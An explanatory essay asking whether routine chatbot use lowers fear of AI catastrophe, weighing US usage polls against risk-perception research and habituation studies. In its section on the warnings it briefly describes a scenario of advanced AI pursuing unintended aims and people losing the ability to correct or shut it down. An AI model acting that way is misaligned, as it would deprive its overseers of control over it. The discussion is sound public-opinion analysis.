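# Everyday chatbot use and fear of AI catastrophe: does familiarity reduce dread?

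## The claim that everyday chatbot use calms fear of AI

People tend to fear a risk less when they know it well, chose to take it and feel able to control it. AI has become far more familiar since late 2022, and hundreds of millions of people who had never knowingly used an AI system now ask one for recipes, help with an email or medical advice. In the same period, some of the best-known researchers in the field have warned that more advanced systems could cause human extinction. It is plausible that everyday use makes these warnings less frightening, and that someone who chats with an AI every day will find it hard to believe that its successors might kill everyone, but this is surprisingly difficult to test.

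### From novelty to routine

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The American company OpenAI released one such chatbot, ChatGPT, as a research preview on November 30, 2022, and it had a million users within five days, according to *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an anniversary article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. By OpenAI's count, weekly users grew from 100 million in November 2023 to 400 million in February 2025 and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026.

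Company totals are a poor guide to how many people in a given country use chatbots, or how often. For the United States, the longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 33% of US adults had used a chatbot in the summer of 2024 and that 49% were using one in February 2026. Daily users made up 24% of adults. The share using ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Before 2026, Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which included anyone who had tried one once and given up. It now asks whether they use one, so the figures probably understate the growth.

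Surveys from Elon University, in North Carolina, found higher figures. In May 2026, 65% of US adults had used an LLM in the past week, according to Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), which describes this as a rise from 52% in early 2025. But the 52%, from the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), is the share of adults who *ever* use an LLM. In that survey, only 27% used one several times a week or more. Weekly use in January 2025 was therefore between 27% and 52%, and growth since then was probably steeper than the published comparison suggests.

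Other pollsters get lower numbers. In March 2026, half of Americans had used an AI service in the past week, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), a poll run with the research group Epoch AI. A month earlier, YouGov (2026) found that 63% had used AI at some time but only 23% used it regularly. The 23% is close to Pew's 24% for daily use, and to the 21% who used AI daily for personal activities in November 2025 in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). So by early 2026 most Americans had tried AI, but only about a quarter of adults used it daily. Any claim about the effects of *routine* use is about this smaller group.

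Not every survey shows AI use rising. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans in the spring and summer of 2026 how often they had used or interacted with AI in the past month. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share answering "almost every day" fell from 22% to 16% between the two surveys, while the share answering "never" rose from 16% to 21%. Summer holidays may explain some of the change, and four months is a short time. Use has clearly grown over the longer run.

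### The warnings

A catastrophic AI scenario is one in which advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human control. In the usual version, developers build systems that outperform people at most tasks, the systems pursue aims that nobody intended, and people discover too late that they can no longer correct the systems or switch them off. Philosophers and computer scientists had discussed such possibilities for decades, but the warnings reached a mass audience only in the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority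 alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies were selling chatbots. Many people therefore encountered chatbots and warnings of AI catastrophe within a few months of each other, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

Most of what people dislike about AI is less dramatic than extinction: lost jobs, lost privacy, false information, and children talking to machines. A person can worry a great deal about these and not at all about extinction, or the reverse.

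### The argument in four premises

Set out as an argument, the claim runs as follows.

1. People see less danger in a hazard that is familiar, freely chosen and under their own control.
2. Using a chatbot gives AI those qualities in the user's eyes.
3. People who use chatbots therefore come to fear catastrophic AI scenarios less.
4. As chatbot use spreads through a population, public dread of AI falls.

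Premise 1 comes from the best-established research of any premise in the argument. In this research, known as the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on scales such as dread, familiarity and control, and researchers use the ratings to explain perceived risk. However, finding that people fear familiar hazards less than unfamiliar ones doesn't show that a single hazard becomes less frightening as people get used to it, and the argument depends on that change over time.

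Premise 2 depends partly on what people take "AI" to mean. If they picture a killer robot, using ChatGPT may do nothing to change that image. In February 2026 Pew asked Americans what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that about three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. For many people, then, the chatbot has become the standard example of AI, and some are familiar with it in a way that people are with few other technologies. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with LLMs, and that a third of this group consider the bot a friend.

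It is more doubtful that people choose to use AI. Six in ten adults in Pew's survey read the AI summaries at the top of search results, but presumably few sought them out. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, people who avoid AI complained repeatedly that search engines and built-in features force it on them. People who encounter AI this way become familiar with it without choosing it. By the logic of premise 1, the familiarity should reduce their fear and the lack of choice should increase it.

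Most of the difficulty lies in premise 3, which makes two claims. The first is that reduced fear of the chatbot a person uses spreads to AI in general, or to catastrophic scenarios. It may not, just as a dog owner who is relaxed about the family spaniel may still be afraid of wolves. The second is that using chatbots causes people to fear AI less. This effect is easily confused with self-selection, the tendency of people who already like or trust AI to become its users. When OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed one billion active users, it offered an explanation, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026): "As people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply." The company was presumably not referring to fear of extinction, but its explanation puts confidence before use. If that is the usual order, heavy users would be calmer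 than other people even if using a chatbot had never calmed anyone.

It would help to know whether people who fear AI avoid chatbots. Pew asked non-users why they don't use them, and six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of worries about data privacy and accuracy. But the five reasons listed did not include thinking AI is dangerous to humanity, so the answers don't show how many of the non-users, who make up half the country, stay away out of fear.

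Premise 4 moves from individuals to the population. Chatbot use in Pew's series rose by 16 percentage points in about a year and a half. Suppose that taking up a chatbot makes a person 10 points less likely to fear an AI catastrophe. Public fear would then fall by 0.16 × 10, or 1.6 points. A typical national poll has a margin of error of about three points, so a fairly substantial effect on individuals could go undetected in the national figures. A single alarming news story might also outweigh it. A large fall in public fear would be too big for new users alone to explain, and might instead reflect existing users growing steadily calmer or the warnings dropping out of the news. Either premise 3 or premise 4 could therefore be true while the other is false.

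### The rival prediction

The opposite view is that using capable AI makes the danger more vivid. A warning about machines that outthink people sounds like fiction to someone who has only used a voice assistant that mishears song titles, but it is harder to dismiss after watching a program write in ten seconds a report that would have taken them a day. On this view, use removes the most comfortable objection to the catastrophic scenario, that machines will never be clever enough.

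Something like this happened to at least one expert. Hinton, who had watched the systems improve more closely than almost anyone, told *The New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer did.

In early 2025, 49% of LLM users thought the models they used were smarter than themselves, and by May 2026 the share was 56%, according to Rainie and Anderson. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked users in January 2025 about the coming decade, 53% thought it likely that AI models would surpass human intelligence in the most important ways, and 40% thought it likely that the models would develop their own identity and goals. Those are two elements of a catastrophic AI scenario. Users were more hopeful about a third, loss of control, with 55% thinking it likely that humans would control the models.

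None of this establishes the rival prediction. The centre put these questions only to users, so there are no non-users to compare them with, and the 2026 users include many people who were not users in 2025. People can also think a machine is clever without thinking it is dangerous. Using a chatbot can also lower someone's opinion of its abilities. In the 2026 survey, 51% of users said they had entirely abandoned a bot because it performed badly, and such users may reasonably doubt that it could threaten humanity. They too would be less afraid, but because they think the machine is incapable, which is a different reason from the one in premise 1.

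### Four kinds of study

The claim and its rival lead to different predictions about who is afraid and how fear changes. Four kinds of studies are relevant, and they differ a good deal in what they can establish.

A survey conducted once can show that users and non-users differ at that moment. *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,501 US adults that the polling firm Morning Consult conducted for Washington AI Network in May 2026. On nearly every question, daily users answered 20 to 40 points apart from the country as a whole, a very large gap for an opinion survey. Using AI may have changed people's minds, people who already thought differently may have taken up AI, or both. A single survey cannot distinguish these explanations, however precise it is.

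A repeated survey of fresh samples puts the same questions to new people at intervals. Quinnipiac University (2026), for example, found that 51% of Americans had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% eleven months earlier. Such surveys are the natural evidence for premise 4 because they follow the public as a whole. But their results are comparable only while the questions stay the same. When Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) began a monthly tracker in October, the group warned that even small revisions, such as "past 7 days" for "past week", may affect comparison with its polls from March and July. Repeated surveys can also miss changes that cancel out, since the total stays the same if a tenth of the public becomes frightened while another tenth calms down.

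Seeing that movement requires a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once. Many pollsters also use "panel" for a standing pool of volunteers from which they draw every sample, but a panel survey must match each person's answers over time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this in 2026, interviewing 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer. It asked about building new data centres, the large computing sites on which AI runs, in the respondent's own area. Comparing the overall totals gives a rise in opposition of 11.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 16.6), while following the same individuals gives 12.5 points (9.0 to 16.1). The estimates are similar, but the second interval is narrower because each person serves as their own comparison. People's reports of how often they used AI correlated at only 0.66 between the two waves, where 1 would be perfect consistency,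 so reported use shifted considerably in four months, through real change or careless answering. Researchers can use a panel to check whether people who took up chatbots afterwards grew calmer than people who did not, but they cannot rule out that something else, such as a new job, led to both the chatbot use and the change of mood.

Only a randomised experiment deals with that problem directly. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use a chatbot and others not to. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including how they felt about AI beforehand, so the chatbot very probably caused any difference that appears afterwards. But an experiment usually lasts minutes or weeks, while the claim concerns habits that form over years. It is also increasingly hard to find participants who are new to chatbots, since about half of American adults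 already use them.

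## Why some dangers feel worse than others

Research on why people fear some hazards more than others began with the question of how much risk a society accepts in return for the benefits of a technology. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer it by comparing deaths with economic benefits for several common industries and activities, rather than by asking people for their opinions. He assumed that society had already found roughly the right balance by trial and error, so that he could infer people's preferences from accident figures.

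*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, summarises Starr's two main findings. The risk people accepted rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they accepted about eight times the risk from an activity that brought twice the benefit. For the same benefit, people accepted about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives.

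The belief that freely chosen dangers bother people less comes in large part from Starr's factor of 1,000, which depends on how he sorted the activities. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, objects that this sorting would count sailing one's own boat as voluntary and taking a car ferry as involuntary, although nobody has to board a ferry. Another difference between the two, such as who is steering, might explain the result equally well.

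Starr's data also concern how much risk people accept rather than how much they perceive. A skier may think skiing is very dangerous and go anyway. Premise 1 is about perceived danger, so testing it requires asking people how dangerous they think something is.

### Thirty hazards and nine scales

In a study published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs questioned 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. In 2013 two psychologists at Columbia University repeated the study with as few changes as they could. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes the procedure and compares the two sets of results.

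Some participants first judged only the risk of dying from each item, counting everyone it affects. The risks of electricity, for example, included those to coal miners. They ranked the items, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item twice as risky got 20. Other participants scored benefits the same way, ignoring risks. Everyone then decided whether each item's risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to be.

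Last, everyone rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales. They judged whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether harm is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed to it know the risk, how well scientists know it, and whether personal skill or care can prevent harm. They also judged whether the risk is new or old, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

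The researchers averaged the answers to give each hazard one score for perceived risk and one on each scale. They then checked whether hazards seen as riskier also scored higher on each scale. A correlation measures this from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.64 with dread and 0.67 with the likelihood of death in a mishap. (Fox-Glassman and Weber print the second figure with a minus sign, but this must be a slip, because they describe their own positive result as in the same direction.) Perceived risk had almost no correlation with voluntariness (0.08), control (−0.04) or newness (0.05).

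In the founding study of the psychometric paradigm, the three qualities in premise 1 had almost no relationship with how risky people thought a hazard was. The 2013 ratings help explain why, because they show that people can see a hazard as voluntary and still think it is dangerous. Participants considered smoking and skiing about equally voluntary, at 1.66 and 1.57 on the seven-point scale, but gave smoking a risk score of 56 and skiing 29.

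Familiarity and control may have more to do with which hazards people tolerate than with how much harm they expect. Slovic and colleagues report that these qualities, along with catastrophic potential, fairness and knowledge, seem to influence how perceived risks and benefits combine to make a hazard acceptable. If so, someone could grow comfortable with a technology without changing their view of how much harm it might do.

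### Two factors

Many of the nine scales overlap. For example, people tend to rate voluntary risks as controllable and well known. Fischhoff and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method for summarising overlapping measurements, to reduce the nine scales to a smaller number. Suppose a teacher has marks for a class in nine subjects. Pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry, and pupils who do well in French tend to do well in Latin. Two scores per pupil, one for mathematics and one for languages, might then capture most of the information in the nine marks. Factor analysis calculates such scores from the correlations between subjects. In the 1978 study, the hazards correspond to the pupils and the scales to the subjects.

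A scale's loading is its correlation with a factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the variation on that scale that the factor accounts for. In 1978, voluntariness had a loading of 0.89 on the first factor, so that factor accounted for 79% (0.89²) of the differences between hazards in voluntariness. Across all nine scales, the first factor accounted for 59% of the variation and the second for 21%. Researchers name the factors after the calculation by looking at which scales have high loadings, and they eventually called these two the unknown factor and the dread factor.

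The table gives the loadings from both studies, as Fox-Glassman and Weber report them. A minus sign means that hazards that score high on the scale tend to score low on the factor.

| Scale, with the meaning of a high score | Correlation with perceived risk, 1978 | Unknown factor, 1978 | Dread factor, 1978 | Unknown factor, 2013 | Dread factor, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness: involuntary | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
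| Immediacy: delayed | not significant | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Known to the people exposed: not known | −0.20 | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Known to science: not known | not significant | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Control: controllable | −0.04 | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Newness: old | 0.05 | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Deaths: many at once | not significant | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
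| Dread: dreaded | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Severity: certain to be fatal | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

In the 1978 study, control, voluntariness and familiarity all belonged mainly to the first factor, and the second consisted largely of severity. Control and voluntariness joined the dread factor in later studies by the same researchers. Textbooks usually put them there too, and put familiarity in the unknown factor. In the 2013 data, control belongs clearly to dread, while voluntariness is split almost equally between the two factors. The grouping depends partly on which hazards the researchers include and whom they ask, so it would be a mistake to treat the two factors as fixed parts of the mind.

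### Nuclear power and the bicycle

The best-known version of the result is the map in Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), which plots 81 hazards, with dread increasing from left to right and the unknown factor from bottom to top. By then the dread factor combined lack of control, gut-level dread, catastrophic and fatal effects, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Hazards high on the unknown factor were new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. Reactor accidents are in the top right corner and bicycles in the bottom left.

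Radiation alone doesn't explain why people rated nuclear power as so risky. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared it with medical X-rays, which also expose people to radiation. Participants rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of every scale, and X-rays as more voluntary, more familiar, less dreaded and less likely to kill. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, but a third lay group, members of a community organisation called the Active Club, ranked it eighth.

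How risky people thought nuclear power was seems to have depended heavily on what they expected in a bad year. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in the coming year. The authors thought the potential for disaster explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its small number of deaths in an ordinary year. Years of uneventful operation don't settle this kind of worry, because people who have it already expect most years to be uneventful.

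According to Slovic and colleagues, dread is the most important factor on the map. The higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier people think it is, and the more they want strict regulation. If a technology becomes familiar and people's views of it otherwise stay the same, it moves down the map, towards the known, but not left, away from dread. On this account, its perceived risk should change little. For everyday use to reduce fear of a catastrophe substantially, it would also have to change people's sense of whether anyone can control the technology, or of how many people it could kill.

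### Accidents as signals

Familiarity may matter more after something has gone wrong. One simple way to estimate how much an accident disturbs society is to raise the number of deaths to some power α. If α is greater than 1, one large accident counts for more than many small ones with the same total deaths. With α at 1.2, for example, a crash that kills 100 people has the impact of about 250 separate accidents that kill one person each. But any such formula gives zero for an accident that kills nobody.

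In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had a serious accident. It caused no immediate deaths, and Slovic and colleagues write that scientists expected few if any later cancer deaths, yet it affected the structure and viability of the whole nuclear industry. The researchers suggested that the formula left out the unknown factor. If a hazard seems poorly understood, people can take a small failure as a signal event, a sign that the hazard is worse than anyone thought.

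Slovic contrasts train crashes with accidents at reactors or genetic engineering laboratories. A train crash can kill many people yet cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because people believe they understand trains. A minor reactor accident may cause far more alarm if it looks like a warning of catastrophe. So familiarity could make the public less easily alarmed by bad news, even if it didn't reduce their fear at other times. This effect would last only as long as people thought they understood the technology, and an accident might alarm them more because it contradicted their everyday experience.

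Alarm can also spread beyond the thing that failed, though not to everything with similar risks. After someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, people became afraid of other over-the-counter medicines but not of foods, which a poisoner could have tampered with just as easily. Slovic and colleagues link this to work by the psychologists Johnson and Tversky, who asked people directly which hazards resembled one another. People considered homicide similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the usual risk scales were very different from theirs. Fear seems to spread between hazards that people intuitively see as similar. Reassurance might spread in the same way, from one kind of AI to whatever people consider similar, but the Tylenol case is evidence only about fear.

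### Thirty-five years of getting used to things

By 2013, people had had another 35 years to get used to most of the 30 hazards from 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber put the 1978 questions to 75 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The ranking of the hazards by risk had changed little, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies.

On the seven-point scales, the hazards' average ratings had moved 0.92 points towards "old", 0.80 points towards "known precisely" by the people exposed, 0.59 points towards "controllable" and 0.39 points towards "voluntary". By premise 1, each change should have made the hazards less frightening. But average dread barely changed, going from 2.85 to 2.84. The familiarity argument predicts something close to the low end of the dread scale, which describes a risk that people have learned to live with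 and can think about calmly.

Participants in 2013 found more of the risks acceptable than those in 1978. The 1978 group judged the current level of risk acceptable in 40% of cases and too high in 50%, while the 2013 figures were 66% and 26%. That would fit the idea that familiarity makes people more tolerant of risks without changing how much they dread them. However, many of the activities had become safer in the meantime, and the environmentally minded League members surveyed in 1978 may have had stricter standards than the mixed group of internet users surveyed in 2013. This difference between the groups could also have hidden a real fall in dread.

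Individual hazards changed in different ways. Nuclear power had been an outlier on both factors in 1978 but ranked only tenth on the unknown factor in 2013. It remained highly dreaded, and its risk score of 64 was second only to handguns. Commercial aviation had moved further down the two factors than any other form of transport, during decades when air accidents and deaths declined while passenger numbers grew. Vaccination and American football had moved up on both. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that news about concussion taught people how much doctors still didn't know about the long-term effects of head injuries, so more information can make a familiar activity seem less well understood.

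In the 2013 data, the unknown factor predicted perceived risk at least as well as dread did. A one-unit increase in dread went with a risk score 4.36 points higher, while a one-unit increase in the unknown factor went with a score 4.48 points lower. Participants rated better-known hazards as riskier. Handguns, smoking, firefighting and motor vehicles all have high risk scores, and people exposed to them know roughly what could happen.

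These results compare different hazards, such as guns and food colouring, at one moment, so they don't show that getting to know a hazard makes people more afraid of it. They also depend on what familiarity means. When Fox-Glassman and Weber analysed all nine scales together, they found that hazards seemed riskier if the people exposed knew the risks well, but old hazards seemed less risky than new ones. The two scales have a correlation of −0.86, so their effects are hard to separate with only 30 hazards. The distinction is still worth keeping because a person can know a product very well and have no idea what risks it carries.

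### Liking a technology

Liking chatbots could also explain why users are calm, even without any effect of familiarity or control. People may judge a technology's risks partly by how they feel about the technology as a whole, a shortcut that psychologists call the affect heuristic. If they like it, they judge its risks to be low and its benefits high, and if they dislike it, they do the reverse. In 1994 Alhakami and Slovic reported that people who saw greater benefit in a technology tended to see less risk in it, and that this pattern was linked to how much they liked or disliked it overall. The pattern differs from reality, where high risks and high benefits often go together because people abandon dangerous things that have no use.

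Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson tested the explanation experimentally in 2000. Time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, strengthened the inverse relationship between participants' judgments of risk and benefit. In another experiment, they gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, then measured how people judged the other. Being told that the benefits were high could lower the perceived risk, even though participants had learned nothing new about the risk. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the map, because the researchers changed one thing and observed the result.

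Fox-Glassman and Weber's study and the 1978 study both found essentially no relationship between the average risk and average benefit ratings of thirty hazards. This seems to contradict the affect heuristic, but in both studies one group rated risks and another rated benefits, so nobody's liking for a technology could influence both ratings. People also differ in how they relate risk to benefit. Slovic and colleagues describe a study by Tiemann and Tiemann in which some participants saw beneficial activities as safe, as the heuristic predicts, while others readily described an activity as both very useful and very risky.

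If chatbots calm people because people like them, users whose fears decline should also come to see greater benefits in AI. Someone who constantly uses a chatbot at work but resents it would be familiar with AI but no calmer. A person who read an enthusiastic article about AI might become less afraid without ever using it.

### Averages and individual people

Sjöberg mainly objects that averaging makes the psychometric paradigm look much more successful than it is. Studies of average ratings, such as the 1978 study, seem to explain 60% or more of the variation in perceived risk, but the figure drops to about 20% for individual people's ratings.

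Simple arithmetic shows how that can happen. Suppose each rating combines a shared part, which depends on the hazard and has a variance of 1, and a personal part, which differs independently from person to person and has a variance of 4. The shared part then accounts for 20% of the total variance. Averaging over 75 people leaves the shared part unchanged but divides the variance of the personal part by 75, to about 0.05. The shared part now accounts for about 95% (1/1.05) of the variance in the averages, even though each person's ratings are no more predictable than before.

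Defenders of the method can reply that averages suit the original researchers' question, which was why the public fears some hazards more than others. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) also provides some evidence that the usual factors explain individuals' judgments better than researchers had thought. However, the two factors it uses are catastrophic potential and social and personal exposure, not familiarity.

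A map of average ratings compares hazards rather than people, so it can't establish that people who use chatbots more fear AI catastrophe less. Even if the public feared familiar hazards less on average, the people who knew a particular hazard best might still fear it most.

Some of Sjöberg's other objections apply directly to premise 1. He finds that novelty has only a weak influence on perceived risk, and argues that the paradigm missed an important factor, the sense that a technology tampers with nature. He also thinks dread is probably a consequence of perceived risk rather than its cause, since a person who concludes that something could kill millions will come to dread it. The correlation between dread and perceived risk would look the same either way.

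People's attitudes to risk may also come before their chatbot use. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* describes a model of how people perceive the risk of nuclear waste. The model starts from a person's attitude to nuclear power, their specific fear of radiation and their general sensitivity to risk. Some people worry about virtually every risk and others about almost none. A person who worries about everything might both avoid chatbots and fear an AI catastrophe, without either causing the other.

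In separate work, Sjöberg finds that knowledge of a hazard explains very little of the difference in perceived risk among ordinary people, and the small correlation disappears when knowledge is self-rated. Experts often see less danger in their own field than the public does, but he points out that they may have felt that way before they entered it. Someone who was never frightened of radiation is more likely to become a nuclear engineer. The same self-selection complicates comparisons between chatbot users and other people.

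Control has a clearer effect when people consider their own safety. Most people rate a risk as larger for others than for themselves, and Sjöberg reports that this gap tends to be wider for hazards they feel they can control, such as smoking. In a 1999 survey of the Swedish population, he and colleagues found a wide gap for the risks of information technology, which surprised them because earlier technologies had rarely produced one. People worried about viruses and credit card fraud, but mainly for others, apparently believing they could protect themselves. Such a belief can reassure people only about dangers they could avoid by being careful, so it offers little reassurance about a disaster that would strike everyone.

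Barnett and Breakwell argued in 2001 that experience of a hazard affects people differently depending on whether they took on the risk voluntarily. This seriously complicates premise 1, which treats familiarity as a single thing that reduces fear wherever it occurs. Years of skiing without a broken leg may well make a skier more confident, while years of living beside a factory that nobody asked for might just give residents more occasions to worry about it. A survey that only counts how often people encounter AI mixes chosen and unchosen experience, though there is little reason to expect both to have the same effect.

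## Habituation and the processes confused with it

The psychometric paradigm can't explain how a single hazard would become less frightening to someone who encounters it every day. People usually attribute this to habituation, but they use the word loosely for several different processes. Those processes lead to different expectations about who calms down, how long the calm lasts and what ends it.

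### A response that fades

Habituation is a decline in the response to a repeated stimulus, as when someone who moves into a house on a main road hears every lorry for the first few nights and then sleeps through them. Tired muscles or dulled senses can produce a similar decline, so researchers call a decline habituation only after ruling those out, as Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*.

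Thompson and Spencer listed nine features of habituation in 1966, and Florida State University's course handout *Characteristics of Habituation* summarises them. In 2007, researchers who study habituation in many species met to revise the list. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) reports that they changed little but added a tenth feature, that some of the decline in response can last.

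Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues use a model to show how such a decline could arise. In the model, a stimulus acts on many elements in memory. When the stimulus appears, 80% of the available elements become active and produce the response. At each later moment, 10% of the active elements enter a resting state, where the stimulus can't reactivate them, and 2% of the resting elements become available again. If the stimulus returns after 32 moments, about half the elements are still resting, so the second response peaks at about half the height of the first.

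This short-term effect wears off during a long break. In the model, a more lasting decline develops because the surroundings come to predict the stimulus, and this decline depends on being in those surroundings. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be specific to the context in which it developed. Someone used to a chatbot's voice on an office computer might still find it unnerving coming from a toy in a child's bedroom.

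### Ten predictions about fear of AI

For a chatbot user, the repeated stimulus is the chatbot. A news story, a film or the user's own thoughts are more likely to trigger fear of extinction, so habituation to the chatbot would reduce that fear only if it spread to these quite different stimuli.

The response also needs defining. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes immediate reactions to a risk, such as fear and dread, from the emotions people expect to feel later if things turn out badly. Habituation would most naturally reduce the immediate reactions. A person could stop feeling uneasy about AI and still tell a pollster that it has a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

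The table summarizes the ten features in Rankin and colleagues' list and shows what each would mean for someone whose fear of AI was habituating.

| Feature of habituation | Prediction about fear of AI |
|---|---|
| The response falls with repetition, then levels off | Fear drops most in the early weeks of use, and the thousandth conversation changes little |
| The response recovers at least partly after a pause | People who stop using chatbots become more afraid again |
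| After several rounds of repetition and recovery, the decline is faster or deeper | A user who returns after a break calms down faster than the first time |
| More frequent repetition brings a faster decline, and a faster recovery afterwards | Daily users calm down sooner than weekly users, and lose their calm sooner when they stop |
| Weak stimuli habituate faster, and very intense ones may not habituate at all | Unease about odd answers fades before terror of extinction, which may not fade |
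| Repetition goes on having effects after the response has levelled off | Of two equally calm users, the one with the longer history stays calm longer after stopping |
| The decline is partly specific to the stimulus | Users lose more of their fear of chatbots than of military robots |
| A different stimulus can restore the response (dishabituation) | A shocking event makes even a familiar chatbot seem sinister again |
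| The restoring stimulus has less effect each time it recurs | Each successive AI scandal revives less fear than the last |
| Some of the decline can last for hours, days or weeks | Part of the calm survives a short break |

Checking whether fear returns after a break from chatbots is an especially useful way to tell habituation from a change of opinion. A month without AI should make people somewhat more uneasy if they had merely got used to it, but it gives them no reason to change their minds if they had concluded from good evidence that AI is safe. Researchers could test this by interviewing the same people before and after they give up chatbots, although those who quit because of a bad experience would have another reason to worry.

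All ten predictions are analogies. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues note that researchers derived the list mostly from simple responses, such as startle in rats and leg movements in cats with severed spinal cords. A belief about the future of humanity may behave very differently from these responses.

Repetition can also strengthen a response, which is called sensitisation. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues describe how a repeated unpleasant stimulus can teach an animal to react emotionally to the setting, and how this can hide any habituation. A user who finds each new model disturbingly clever might go through something similar, so repeated contact alone doesn't guarantee that fear will decline.

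### Mere exposure

People also tend to like things more after seeing them often, which is called the mere exposure effect. In experiments published in 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed participants invented words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers, some only once or twice and others up to 25 times. Participants gave more favourable ratings to the items they had seen more often, although they had learned nothing about them.

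Habituation is easy to confuse with other processes that result from repetition and could leave a person less worried. But habituation weakens responses to pleasant things as well as unpleasant ones. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) report in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* that animals will work to switch on a light, but that their efforts decline markedly within a session. The light loses its appeal even though, unlike food, it can't fill them up.

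Habituation should make chatbot users less excited about AI as well as less afraid of it, until they find it rather dull. Mere exposure should also reduce their fear, but make them like AI more. A survey that measures only worry can't distinguish these two outcomes.

Mere exposure also doesn't require use, so a person who sees the ChatGPT logo on buses and reads AI summaries above their search results should warm to AI even if they never start a conversation with a chatbot. Comparing users with non-users would then understate the effect of familiarity, because both groups have had plenty of exposure. But the effect may be weaker or absent for AI, because many people already have strong feelings about it, whereas Zajonc's invented words meant nothing to his participants beforehand.

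### Learning that something is harmless

A child who is afraid of dogs after being bitten may lose the fear by meeting many friendly dogs. Psychologists call this process extinction, the weakening of a learned response. *The Role of the Entorhinal Cortex in Extinction* distinguishes extinction from habituation, which weakens an unlearned reaction to something new.

Some of the unease people feel when they first use a chatbot may be a natural reaction to novelty, but fear of an AI takeover must be largely learned, from films, news and conversation. If using chatbots reduces that fear, the process is probably more like a child losing a learned fear than like someone who lives beside a main road getting used to sleeping through the traffic.

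A person can unlearn a fear only if experience can contradict the expectation behind it. Someone who expects a chatbot to be rude, incomprehensible or useless can discover within an hour that it isn't, but using today's system for everyday tasks teaches them little about whether a much more capable one will seize control in 2040. This process should therefore reduce fears that an ordinary conversation can test, and have much less effect on fear of catastrophe. It should also have the most effect on people who began with definite fears, since the others have little to unlearn. Researchers could survey people before their first use about what they think will go wrong, then survey them again later to see which worries have gone.

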